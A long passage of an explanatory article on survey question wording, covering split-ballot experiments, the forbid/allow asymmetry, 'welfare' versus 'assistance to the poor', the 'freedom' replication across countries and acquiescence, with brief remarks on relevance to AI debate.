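# Question wording and response-order effects: what survey experiments show and what they imply for AI debate

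## How survey experiments on wording work

Survey answers depend partly on a question's wording, the answers it offers and its place in the questionnaire. Since the 1940s, researchers have measured these effects by giving random parts of a sample different versions of the same question. In one of the earliest and best-known examples, the American pollster Elmo Roper asked some people in 1940 whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "allow" them. Of the first group, 54% would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second would not allow them, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of a later study that repeated the experiment.

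An *edit* is any change to a question's words, offered answers or order that still asks about roughly the same thing. The *shift* is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of respondents giving an answer under two versions. In Roper's case, it was 21 points. A wording effect is a shift caused by new words, a response-order effect is one caused by the order of the offered answers, and a question-order effect is one caused by the preceding questions. These effects also matter for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, because the systems choose how to word their claims.

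### The split-ballot experiment

The researcher randomly splits one sample in half and asks each half a different version of a question, keeping the rest of the questionnaire the same. Because the split is random, the halves differ in age, party and temperament only by chance. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to the wording.

Gallup's polling on President Clinton in August 1998 shows why the random split matters. The public seemed to have turned against Clinton after he admitted to an affair, but Gallup had also changed its question, which now opened with "Thinking about Bill Clinton as a person". Comparing polls from before and after the admission could not separate the effect of the news from the effect of the wording. The next day Gallup gave each wording to a random half of a sample. Responses to the older wording showed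 no sign of a big change, CBS News recounts, so the new introduction had produced the apparent drop.

Two halves of a sample can give different results by chance even when they are asked the same question. If a share p of the public would say yes and each half has n people, the difference between the halves has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n). With p at 50% and 500 people per half, that is √0.001, or about 3.2 points. About 95 times in 100, the halves would differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 6 points. A gap of 4 points could therefore easily be noise, but a shift of 21 points is far outside that margin.

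The reverse mistake, missing a real shift, is easier to make. With 500 people per half, a real shift of 6 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so a "no effect" result from an ordinary poll is weak evidence that an edit does nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d (80% power), each half needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1−p)/d² people, where p is the share giving the answer being measured. When p is near 50%, each half needs about 390 people for a 10-point shift, 1,570 for 5 points and 9,800 for 2 points. A poll of 1,000 people, split in two, can reliably detect shifts of about 9 points or more. These figures assume simple random sampling; surveys that pick households in geographical clusters, as many national ones do, usually have wider margins of error.

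Comparing the halves also hides changes that cancel out, as Krosnick (2010) points out in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*. If version B changes 15% of people from no to yes and 10% from yes to no, the net shift is only 5 points, even though a quarter of all answers depended on the version. Asking everyone both versions would in principle identify who changed, but people remember their first answer and want to stay consistent with it, or they assume the questions must differ and look for a distinction the researcher never intended. One study suggested that leaving 20 minutes between the versions is enough to prevent this, but Krosnick doubts that any single interval suits every question and prefers separate groups.

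### From Rugg and Cantril to Schuman and Presser

Donald Rugg published Roper's result in 1941. He and the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril then wrote the chapter on question wording in Cantril's *Gauging public opinion* (1944), the first systematic examination of the new polling methods. Stanley Payne's manual *The Art of Asking Questions* followed in 1951. Its title matched the view of the time. Cantril called question design "an art, not a science" that year, and *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* cites his phrase as the traditional attitude.

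This line of experiments then largely stopped. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who revived it at the University of Michigan, offered two reasons in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977). They argued that many of the 1940s items were idiosyncratic, so a result about one odd phrase gave little guidance on other questions, and that the early researchers had looked almost exclusively at the percentages for single questions.

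Experienced analysts already distrusted raw percentages on opinion questions and preferred to compare groups, such as graduates and people who left school early. They assumed that a change in wording shifts every group's answers by about the same amount, leaving the differences between groups intact. Schuman and Presser named this assumption "form-resistant correlation". If it holds, wording effects matter only to people who quote single percentages, and most social scientists can ignore them.

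Schuman and Presser tested this assumption on choices that every survey designer has to make: whether to use agree-disagree statements or a forced choice between two positions, whether to list the answers, whether to state both sides, and whether to offer a middle option or a "no opinion" option. Switching between agree-disagree and forced-choice questions, listing the answers or leaving them open, and changing the tone of a word could each alter how answers related to education. The other changes mainly affected the percentages. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation that sometimes fails, and researchers could not have detected the failures from percentages alone.

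The programme led to Schuman and Presser's 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Its data archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (1984), holds over 200 experiments from 34 surveys, mostly of national samples. Schuman and Presser repeated many of their own experiments, and Effortmark notes that compelling first results often did not replicate as they had hoped.

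The field lacked an explanation for these effects. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, had coded hundreds of methodological studies and complained that most of them showed effects in situations too specific to generalise from. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, wrote that researchers remained "largely ignorant" of when such effects would occur and how they worked. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) still made much the same complaint.

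### Four steps to an answer

Most later work uses a psychological account from *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), which divides answering a question into four steps. Different edits to a question affect different steps.

1. **Understanding.** The respondent works out what the question is about. A replacement word acts here if it changes the meaning. Earlier questions can act here too, by suggesting what an unfamiliar term refers to.
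2. **Recall.** Relevant beliefs, feelings and memories come to mind, though never all of them. The respondent gets a sample that over-represents whatever is easiest to reach, which need not be what matters most to that person. Stating the opposing side, naming a politician or asking related questions first can all change the sample.
3. **Judgment.** The respondent weighs what came to mind and combines it into an overall view, often against some standard of comparison. An earlier question can supply the standard.
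4. **Choosing an offered answer.** The respondent fits that view to the available options, and may adjust it to agree with earlier answers or to make a better impression. Adding a middle option or a "don't know" acts here. So does reordering the options, although an option that comes first may also steer recall.

Some respondents skip most of this process. Someone who already believes that abortion is murder can reject the statement that abortion is not taking a life without deliberating much.

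Tourangeau and Rasinski have unusually direct evidence for the first step. They asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a real but obscure proposal before Congress. Support was 27.5% when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 12.5% after neutral questions, and 8.8% when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. People seem to have taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure because they had just answered questions about inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question itself made the issue clear, as we would expect if people had been using the earlier questions to work out what the issue was.

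There is less evidence for most changes to a question, and it is easy to attribute an effect to a step in the answering process after seeing the result. Kalton and Schuman had raised this concern about cognitive explanations in general, warning that a theory may be no more than an after-the-fact fit until it predicts effects or at least explains a variety of known ones. Tourangeau and Rasinski concede that the effects of earlier questions are hard to predict because several processes can operate at once, sometimes shifting answers in opposite directions.

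### Satisficing

All four steps take effort, and a person answering a stranger's questions on the telephone has little reason to try hard. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the most accurate one. In the mild form, the respondent recalls and judges carelessly, and may take the first option that seems acceptable or agree with whatever the statement asserts. In the strong form, the respondent skips recall and judgment and gives an answer that is easy to defend, such as the status quo or "don't know".

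Respondents should be more likely to satisfice when the task is hard, their ability is low or their motivation is low. These factors should also compound one another. An early paper on the idea, *Satisficing*, describes ability and motivation as interacting with the burden the survey creates, so a tired respondent might still cope with an easy question but give up on a hard one.

This theory predicts that response-order effects should be most common in difficult questions, among people with little schooling and late in an interview, and *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* reports that pattern across 548 Gallup telephone experiments. There is also evidence that people answer the same question differently when they make more effort. Charles Cannell and colleagues at Michigan asked some respondents to think carefully, gave them feedback on their answers,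 and had them promise to be accurate and complete. In a small study of media use that Kalton and Schuman describe, 86% of this group reported watching television the day before, compared with 66% of a comparison group, and 38% reported reading the editorial page, compared with 55%. The promise probably encouraged candour as well as effort, though, and we can't tell from these figures how much each mattered.

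Satisficing is unlikely to explain every shift, because response effects occur among all types of respondents, including sophisticated ones, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. This is unsurprising when a new word changes what a question means, since careful readers should be the most likely to notice the change.

### Stored opinions and constructed ones

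The older account of what a wording change affects treats opinion like income. Sudman and Bradburn start with the question of someone's total income in 1973, which has a true answer. The respondent may forget some dividends, leave out winnings at the race track or round up to impress the interviewer. In their model, the reported figure is the true one plus the average of all such response effects. Applied to opinions, the model implies that people hold an attitude and report it with error, and that the researcher's job is to remove the error.

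If people's attitudes are stable, their survey answers must contain a lot of error. Zaller and Feldman report that when Americans were asked the same policy questions in January and June 1980, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, while about 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had concluded in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such matters and answer almost at random out of politeness. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes but their answers are noisy, though they could say little about what the noise consisted of.

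Zaller and Feldman propose that most people construct an answer when asked. Their model makes three assumptions. First, most people hold considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, that point both ways on most issues. Second, they answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third, salience depends partly on chance, but considerations they have thought about recently are more likely to be salient.

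This model can produce both unstable answers and shifts when a question is reworded. If 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. They will give the same answer in two separate interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), without any change of mind in between. If an edit to the question makes liberal considerations easier to recall, an evenly divided person's chance of giving the liberal answer might rise from 50% to 65%. A person whose considerations are all on one side won't shift, so on this model shifts come mostly from ambivalent people.

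Some evidence fits the idea that survey answers shift because people have mixed views. In a 1987 study by Zaller and Feldman, interviewers asked some people what went through their minds as they answered, and asked others to stop and think before answering. On three policy issues, 36 to 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the second. One teacher called for more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted government cut back and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman also cite 1989 work by Tourangeau and colleagues, in which earlier questions moved answers by 19 points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, and did not move other people's answers.

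Other parts of the evidence are less convincing. What people said after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70, but people can make up reasons for an answer they have just given. Remarks made before answering are a cleaner test, and they correlated with the answers at about 0.40, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding error. Unstable answers alone can't decide between the models, since both predict that a person's answers will vary around a stable average. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) varied how questions framed an issue, and the pattern of support changed in only two of the four issue areas.

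The two views are also closer than their labels suggest. Tourangeau and Rasinski regard attitudes as lasting structures in memory, but also hold that people generate each answer on the spot unless they have a ready-made judgment to retrieve. Some people probably have a stored opinion on a given issue and others don't. When someone has a stored opinion, one version of a question can measure it more accurately than another. But if the person constructs an answer on the spot, two versions may draw on different parts of what they think, and there may be no single opinion to measure.

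### Why a shift does not show which version is better

Answers to factual questions can at least be checked. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on family income in which one version of the question asked whether income was more than $5,000 and worked upward, while another started at $25,000 and worked down. In the first version, 37.5% of families reported incomes of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. Both figures cannot be right, and tax or payroll records could in principle show the true share.

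No record exists to check whether someone thinks the government should forbid a speech. A split-ballot experiment on opinions therefore tests whether answers stay the same across wordings, and it usually cannot show which wording is better. Even if answers do not shift, the question may be unsound, because both versions may share the same bias.

To test indirectly which wording is more accurate, Krosnick suggests checking which version's answers correlate more strongly with something they should be related to. If richer people are on average more satisfied with life, the question whose answers track income more closely is probably measuring satisfaction with less error. Another test is to ask again weeks later and see which version gets more consistent answers. Neither test is decisive. A weak correlation may mean the two things aren't related as expected, a strong one may come from a quirk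 that two questions share, and a loaded question can get the same slanted answer every time.

Kalton and Schuman advised researchers to stop relying on any single version of a question and to ask about an important matter through several questions that differ in form, wording and context. The questions need to differ, since Schuman and Presser had found in 1977 that combining items into an index does not adequately solve the problem. An index could fail, for example, if every item were a statement to agree or disagree with and all the statements leaned the same way. A tendency to agree would then bias every item in the same direction, and adding more such items would not cancel the bias.

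## Replacing one word with a near-synonym

"Forbid" and "allow" look like exact opposites, but many people did not treat them that way in Roper's 1940 experiment on speeches against democracy. The figures usually quoted for it leave out respondents who gave no opinion. With those respondents counted, the results that Rugg published were:

| Position | "Allow" version | "Forbid" version |
|---|---|---|
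| Against the speeches | 62% (no) | 46% (yes) |
| For permitting them | 21% (yes) | 39% (no) |
| No opinion | 17% | 15% |

The shift against the speeches is 16 points on this count instead of 21. The share with no opinion was nearly the same for both questions, so it doesn't explain the gap. Among those with an opinion, 75% said no to allowing the speeches and 46% said no to forbidding them, which adds up to 121%. Both halves were random samples of the same public, so at least 21% of people with an opinion would have said no to whichever question they were asked.

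Schuman and Presser found the asymmetry again in the 1970s, and *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites 36 further replications in ten countries. The size of the asymmetry varies a lot. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic) reports that in New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. When the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, asked about marriages between black and white people that same year, 19% said the law should forbid them and 32% said it should not allow them. But the wording made almost no difference when the survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow.

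Bregje Holleman pooled the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 in a 1999 meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. Across questions and experiments, people said "no, not forbid" more often than "yes, allow". The average effect was quite large, but its variance was huge. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) explain that a new experiment will therefore probably show a shift in the expected direction, but the size of the shift is hard to predict and it will occasionally go the other way. Holleman linked part of the variation to the complexity of the issue and concluded that the strength of people's attitudes helps explain it.

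### A different attitude, or a different threshold

Rugg thought that the "forbid" version "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent", as quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. On this account, the word "forbid" reminds people of free speech, which makes some of them less hostile to the speeches than they would otherwise have been.

The other main explanation for the asymmetry is that both verbs sound strong. Forbidding sounds harsh and allowing can sound like approving, so people with mild views say no to whichever question they are asked. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, traced the asymmetry to these indifferent respondents, using data from four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

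A simple model shows how this could work without anyone's opinion changing. Suppose everyone has a position on a scale from hostile to favourable. They say yes to "forbid" only if they are below a low threshold, and yes to "allow" only if they are above a high one. Everyone between the two thresholds says no to both questions, and the shift equals the share in that gap. In Roper's sample, leaving out the "no opinion" answers, 54% would be below the low threshold, 25% above the high one and 21% in between. The model predicts a large shift where many people are lukewarm and almost none where nearly everyone has a firm view, which might be why the question about a communist speaker showed no shift.

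The two accounts differ on whether forbid and allow questions measure the same attitude. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested this with correlations. Survey answers are noisy, so even two questions about the same attitude correlate imperfectly. The standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

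r(corrected) = r(forbid, allow) / √(r(forbid, forbid) × r(allow, allow))

Suppose two forbid questions correlate at 0.60, and so do two allow questions. If a forbid question and an allow question also correlate at 0.60, their correlation after correction for measurement error is 1, and both measure the same thing. If they correlate at only 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.75, and each measures something the other does not. Holleman ran one experiment on environmental issues and another on ethnic groups. In both, after this correction, forbid questions correlated with allow questions as strongly as they did with each other.

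This is good evidence that respondents fall in the same order, from most to least opposed, under "allow" and "forbid". It does not completely rule out Rugg's account, because a correlation stays the same if everyone moves by the same amount. A reminder of civil liberties that softened all respondents' opposition equally would therefore leave the correlation unchanged. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011), in *Agree or Disagree?*, make a related criticism, that the correlations give only indirect evidence about respondents' thinking.

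Response times provide more direct evidence. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, showed respondents each question before its answers. People took equally long to read both versions but longer to choose an answer to the forbid questions, as we would expect if the difficulty lay in translating an opinion into yes or no. However, people normally look back and forth between a question and its answers, which this set-up prevented.

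Kamoen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 28 people during an ordinary web survey on smoking policy. Sixty of the 90 questions had a positive and a negative version, using pairs such as good/bad and easy/difficult as well as forbid/allow. The first reading took the same time in both versions, but people went back to the negative questions more often. With only 28 participants, nearly all of them probably students, the study can't rule out a difference in first reading time. *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*, another eye-tracking study, did find that negative words take slightly longer to read the first time. The large differences again came later, especially when people answered no. Its explanation is that the meanings of yes and no depend on the evaluative word in the question, so that "no, not bad" is a weaker statement than "yes, good".

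If that is right, other pairs of opposites should behave like "forbid" and "allow", and some do. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh ran twelve experiments in which Dutch readers judged a text using thirteen pairs of adjectives. For five pairs, readers gave more favourable ratings when the question used the negative word. For example, they rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The other eight pairs, which included easy/difficult and clear/unclear, showed no consistent difference across the experiments.

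*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports results that a pure threshold account does not easily explain. In three Polish experiments, with 655 participants in total, people gave their attitude to forbidding or allowing barbecues in public places, genetically modified organisms or euthanasia, read arguments for and against, and then gave their attitude again. Those asked about forbidding judged the arguments on both sides more evenly, and their attitudes changed more, than those asked about allowing. If the verb only changed the point at which people say yes, it should not affect how they weigh arguments. Chessa and Holleman had suggested that someone asked to endorse a ban may look for extra reasons before agreeing to something so drastic. The samples were modest, and the 151 people in the barbecue experiment were mostly students, so the results are a reason to doubt that thresholds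 explain the whole effect, but they do not yet establish another explanation of the survey results.

The wording of such questions can also matter outside polling. Many Dutch voters use voting advice applications, websites that compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. Holleman and Kamoen varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements in one such tool during municipal elections, with 31,112 users. Answers shifted both for pairs like forbid/allow and for plain negation with "not", mainly among users who knew less about politics. Kamoen and van de Pol's *I don't know* reports a similar experiment with 41,505 users in Utrecht on "no opinion" answers, which these tools leave out when calculating their advice. Implicit negatives such as "forbid" drew fewer of these answers than "allow" did, while "not allow" drew more, so "forbid" and "not allow" are not interchangeable either.

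### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The largest well-documented shift from renaming an item comes from the General Social Survey, which asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In the mid-1980s, the survey gave random parts of its sample different names for the same items. Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* reports that in 1985, 19.8% said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 65.2% said so of "assistance to the poor". In 1986 the figures were 23.1% and 62.8%. These shifts of 45 and 40 points are about twice the size of Roper's.

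Tom Smith, who analysed the 1984 data, thought "welfare" makes people think of waste and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" makes them think of people in real need. On this account, people associate different things with the same policy. But the two names may also refer to different policies. An American who hears "welfare" may think of cash benefits, whereas "assistance to the poor" could easily include food, housing and medical care. Someone could consistently want more of one and less of the other, in which case the shift in answers would not be an error that better wording could remove.

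Rasinski's breakdowns by education and sex suggest that the names differ in more than tone. A harsher label for the same thing should lower support in every group without changing the order of the groups, as "forbid" seems to do. But in 1986, people with at least some college were more likely than high school graduates to want more spending on welfare (23.5% against 18.3%) and less likely to want more on assistance to the poor (57.3% against 64.8%). In 1985, women were more likely than men to want more spending on welfare (21.7% against 17.5%), but slightly less likely to want more on assistance to the poor (64.0% against 66.6%).

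These reversals are suggestive at best. Both only narrowly reached statistical significance, and Rasinski tested three characteristics of respondents on up to fifteen issues, so we would expect a few such results by chance. The education pattern also appeared in only one of the years. Rasinski acknowledged having only indirect evidence about what respondents were thinking, and proposed asking them afterwards.

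Another comparison from the same survey gives a better idea of the effect's size. In 1984 a third group was asked about "caring for the poor", and 69.6% said the country spent too little on it, against 64.1% for "assistance to the poor". The beneficiaries are plainly the same, so the only change is a warmer word, and it shifted answers by 5.5 points, about an eighth of the gap between "assistance to the poor" and "welfare" a year later. Most of the welfare gap therefore probably comes from what people take "welfare" to be, or whom they picture receiving it, rather than from a general liking for kinder language. All these figures are about forty years old, and Congress replaced the main cash programme in 1996, so "welfare" may well mean something different to respondents today.

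### Other names for issues

The same survey renamed several other items, with mixed results. In 1984, 69.3% thought the country spent too little on "halting the rising crime rate" and 56.5% thought so of "law enforcement". In 1985, 45.7% thought it spent too little on "solving the problems of the big cities" and 20.8% thought so of "assistance to big cities". In these pairs the more popular version names a goal and the less popular one names a means. A person can want crime to fall without thinking that more money for the police will reduce it, so the answers need not conflict.

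The effect of wording on support for drug spending varied with respondents' politics. In 1985, 67.9% of conservatives wanted more spent on "dealing with drug addiction" but only 43.9% on "drug rehabilitation". Among moderates, the figures were 65.5% and 64.0%. Rasinski's explanation is that "rehabilitation" makes people think of addicts, a group with a bad reputation. If so, the word matters mainly to people who already hold that view of addicts, and an average over the whole sample would hide how much it affects them.

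Replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries", or "the military, armaments and defense" with "national defense", produced no consistent shift over the three years, although both pairs looked at least as promising as the "welfare" pair. "Assistance" is the gentler word in the foreign aid pair too, so a gentler word is not always enough to shift answers consistently. Schuman and Presser also found that opinions on abortion stayed the same when the question used "end pregnancy" instead of "abortion". People who have argued about an issue for years probably recognise it whichever term the question uses.

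The effect of a name can also fade. CBS News and The New York Times asked a random half of their samples whether "the result of the war" with Iraq was worth the costs, and the other half whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" was. Frankovic recounts that early in the war, more people said yes when the question mentioned Saddam, but in later polls the difference was small or absent. This may be because most people had settled their view of the war by then, or because removing Saddam had come to seem less impressive, but comparing percentages can't distinguish these explanations.

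### Adding the word "freedom"

Schuman and Presser also tried adding words instead of replacing one. In 1974 they asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. Half heard "should he be allowed to speak, or not?" and the other half heard "should he be allowed the freedom to speak, or not?" The share who would permit the speech was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second. Both groups were making the same decision about the same speech, so the difference is unlikely to come from a change in what the question refers to.

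Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They used probability samples, drawing people at random from the population instead of taking volunteers. The last column of the table shows whether "free" or "freedom" occurs in the usually sung verses of the national anthem.

| Country | Shift from adding "freedom" (points) | "Free" or "freedom" in anthem |
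|---|---|---|
| Germany (two samples) | 8.0 and 4.3 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 5.8 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 4.1 | Yes |
| Canada | 3.5 | Yes |
| United States (two samples combined) | 2.8 | Yes |
| Norway | 1.9 | No |
| Sweden | 1.2 | Yes |
| Denmark | 0.5 | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 | No |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | No |
| France | −0.9 | No |

The shift was statistically significant in the first five countries but not in the other six. Silber and colleagues argue that the effect is limited to certain places, not that it failed to replicate, since it reappeared in both American samples and both German ones. They propose that the word works by connecting the speech to a value, so it should matter only where people care about that value. They tested this with the European Social Survey, which asks people how much they resemble someone who "likes to be free". On a scale from 0 to 1, a country average 0.1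 higher was associated with a shift about 4 points larger (confidence interval 1.5 to 6.9 points).

That test is weaker than it looks, because the European survey covered only eight of the eleven countries and the regression used three predictors. The survey also left out the United States, Canada and Taiwan, three of the five countries where the effect was significant. A second comparison, based on national anthems, covered all eleven. The average shift was 3.8 points in countries whose anthem contains "free" or "freedom" and 0.2 in the rest, a difference much larger than chance would explain. But an anthem is a rough measure of what people value. France, for example, counts as a country without the word, although "liberty" is the first word of its national motto.

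Silber and colleagues' figures also imply margins of error wide enough that the true shift in France, Denmark, Sweden or Norway could be as large as the American one. The edit differed between translations, because the Dutch, Danish and Norwegian versions referred to using one's freedom of expression, which is more specific than freedom. Support also had little room to rise. Even without the extra word, 79% to 94% of people, depending on the country, would permit the speech, compared with 66% of Americans in 1974, and countries that started higher shifted less. So there is fairly strong evidence that the effect differs between groups of countries, but weaker evidence that cultural values are the reason.

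Results within countries fit the idea that the word acts as a reminder. Where the effect appeared, it was about 2.7 points smaller among highly educated people than among everyone else. Silber and colleagues suggest that these people had already connected the speech with freedom, so they didn't need the reminder. Adding the word also had little effect on how countries compared. The percentages under the two wordings correlated at 0.90 across the 11 countries, much as we would expect from the form-resistant correlation that Schuman and Presser described.

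### Reference, association and strength

These experiments involve three different kinds of change, although one edit can produce more than one of them.

A new word may change what the question refers to. "Law enforcement" is one means of "halting the rising crime rate", and "welfare" may be only part of "assistance to the poor". People who answer the two versions differently may be answering different questions. If so, careful, well-informed respondents should show the shift in answers as clearly as anyone. A researcher can check for this by asking people what they thought the question covered, or by describing the policy in identical detail under each name and measuring how much of the shift remains.

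A near-synonym may refer to the same thing but bring different considerations to mind. "Freedom" is the clearest example here. In such cases, the shift in answers should be largest among people who have the relevant belief or value but would not have thought of it unprompted, and it should shrink if both versions of the question mention the consideration. Neither answer is exactly mistaken. The person asked about freedom has taken one more thing into account, and whether that improves the answer depends on whether the other wording left out something important or this one made it weigh too heavily.

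Much of the shift between "forbid" and "allow" seems to come from how strong each answer sounds. People keep roughly the same opinion and the same place relative to others, but "yes, forbid it" commits them to more than "no, don't allow it". The shift should be largest among people with moderate opinions. Offering more answers does not necessarily remove it, since Holleman also found it on a seven-point scale from agree to disagree. Counting "no" answers to one verb is therefore a poor substitute for counting "yes" answers to the other, and researchers who want to know how many people favour a ban have to ask about forbidding.

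## Stating one side or asking for agreement

In Roper's 1940 experiment, at least a fifth of people with an opinion would have said no both to forbidding speeches and to allowing them. When a survey asks whether people agree with a statement, the bias is usually toward yes instead, and some of those who agree would have agreed with the opposite statement too. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The judge of an AI debate is in much the same position, having to accept or reject a claim that someone else worded.

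### How to measure acquiescence

The standard test for acquiescence gives a random half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If nobody acquiesces, the share agreeing with the statement should equal the share disagreeing with its opposite, as Saris, Revilla and colleagues explain in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010).

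Suppose 55% of a town wants a new airport, 45% doesn't, and a fifth of each group agrees with any statement it hears. A survey asks half the town whether they agree that "the airport should be built" and the other half whether they agree that "the airport should not be built". In the first half, that fifth agrees, and so do 55% of the others, for a total of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 64%. In the second half, the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 56%. Each side can truthfully say that a majority agreed with its statement. The two figures add up to 120%, and the extra 20% is the share of people who would have agreed with either statement.

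This calculation assumes that the two statements are exact opposites and that nothing else about their wording affects the answers. In Roper's experiment, the shares saying yes to the two questions add up to only 79%, so the formula would put acquiescence at an impossible minus 21%. If any of those respondents tended to say yes to everything, the strength of the two verbs outweighed that tendency.

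Many statements treated as opposites also allow a position in between. Effortmark describes a 1960 study by Lenski and Leggett that used two statements, one saying that it is hardly fair to bring children into the world and the other that children born today have a wonderful future. Lenski and Leggett took contradictory answers as evidence of acquiescence, but Schuman and Presser pointed out that a person can sensibly disagree with both statements. People who do so lower the total agreement and can hide acquiescence in others. Schuman and Presser called their chapter on the subject "The Acquiescence Quagmire" after finding the effects much less clear-cut than they expected.

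### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues count more than a hundred studies in which some respondents tended to agree with almost any assertion, and they report some support for each of the main explanations. One is politeness, since some people dislike friction and may feel it when they contradict a statement an interviewer has just read aloud. Another is deference. Respondents may assume the statement is the researcher's own view and go along with it, especially if they see the interviewer as having higher status.

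Under the satisficing explanation, people can acquiesce without any social pressure, because they tend to look for evidence for an idea before they look for evidence against it. Someone who hears "I am generally a happy person" thinks of some happy occasions and, if not inclined to look further, agrees. The same person might have agreed with "I am generally an unhappy person" after remembering some bad weeks. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's model of how people construct opinions, since the statement affects which memories come to mind. A respondent who acquiesces may therefore have real reasons for agreeing, but have considered only one side.

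The evidence leans towards shortcuts as the explanation for acquiescence, though not decisively. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) cites 1971 research finding that acquiescence becomes more likely late in a questionnaire. Tiredness explains that better than a fixed personality trait does. Acquiescence also occurs in web surveys, where there is no interviewer to offend, although people could still defer to a researcher they never meet.

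### Agreeing with a statement or choosing between positions

A survey can avoid asking for agreement by naming the competing positions and letting people choose. In 1974 the General Social Survey asked half its sample whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. It asked the other half whether men were better suited, women were better suited, or the two were equally suited. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, compared the results with those from a repeat in 1982. The table gives the percentage saying that men were better suited.

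| Years of schooling | 1974, agree/disagree | 1974, forced choice | 1982, agree/disagree | 1982, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 32.7 |
| 12 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| 13 or more | 38.7 | 28.1 | 24.3 | 19.9 |
| Everyone | 47.0 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 24.4 |

The shift was 14 points in 1974 and 13 points in 1982. Support for the statement fell by about 9 points over the eight years on both versions, so a researcher interested only in the trend could have used either one. The shift's relationship with education is less robust. In 1974, the gap between the least and most educated groups was 18 points with the agree/disagree question and only 5 points with the forced choice. This difference between the versions was borderline significant in 1974 and clearer in 1982, but telephone surveys in between showed it only weakly.

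Acquiescence probably accounts for no more than these 13 or 14 points on this question. The forced choice explicitly offered the answer that men and women are equally suited, while people who got the agree/disagree version had to think of it themselves. Some of the shift may have occurred because this extra answer was attractive.

Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree statements with what they call item-specific questions, whose answers describe the thing being measured. For example, people rate their health from excellent to bad instead of saying whether they agree that it is excellent. This format avoids both acquiescence and an ambiguity in the word "disagree". A person who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, may feel neither happy nor unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak.

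Their experiments were part of the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart, and random groups got different formats the second time. Saris and colleagues used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's reliability (the share of variation in answers that is not random error) and its validity (the share of that non-random variation that reflects the opinion instead of people's habits with the format). Quality is reliability multiplied by validity, so a quality of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variation in answers comes from the opinion the question is supposed to measure.

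| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or true/untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two items) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

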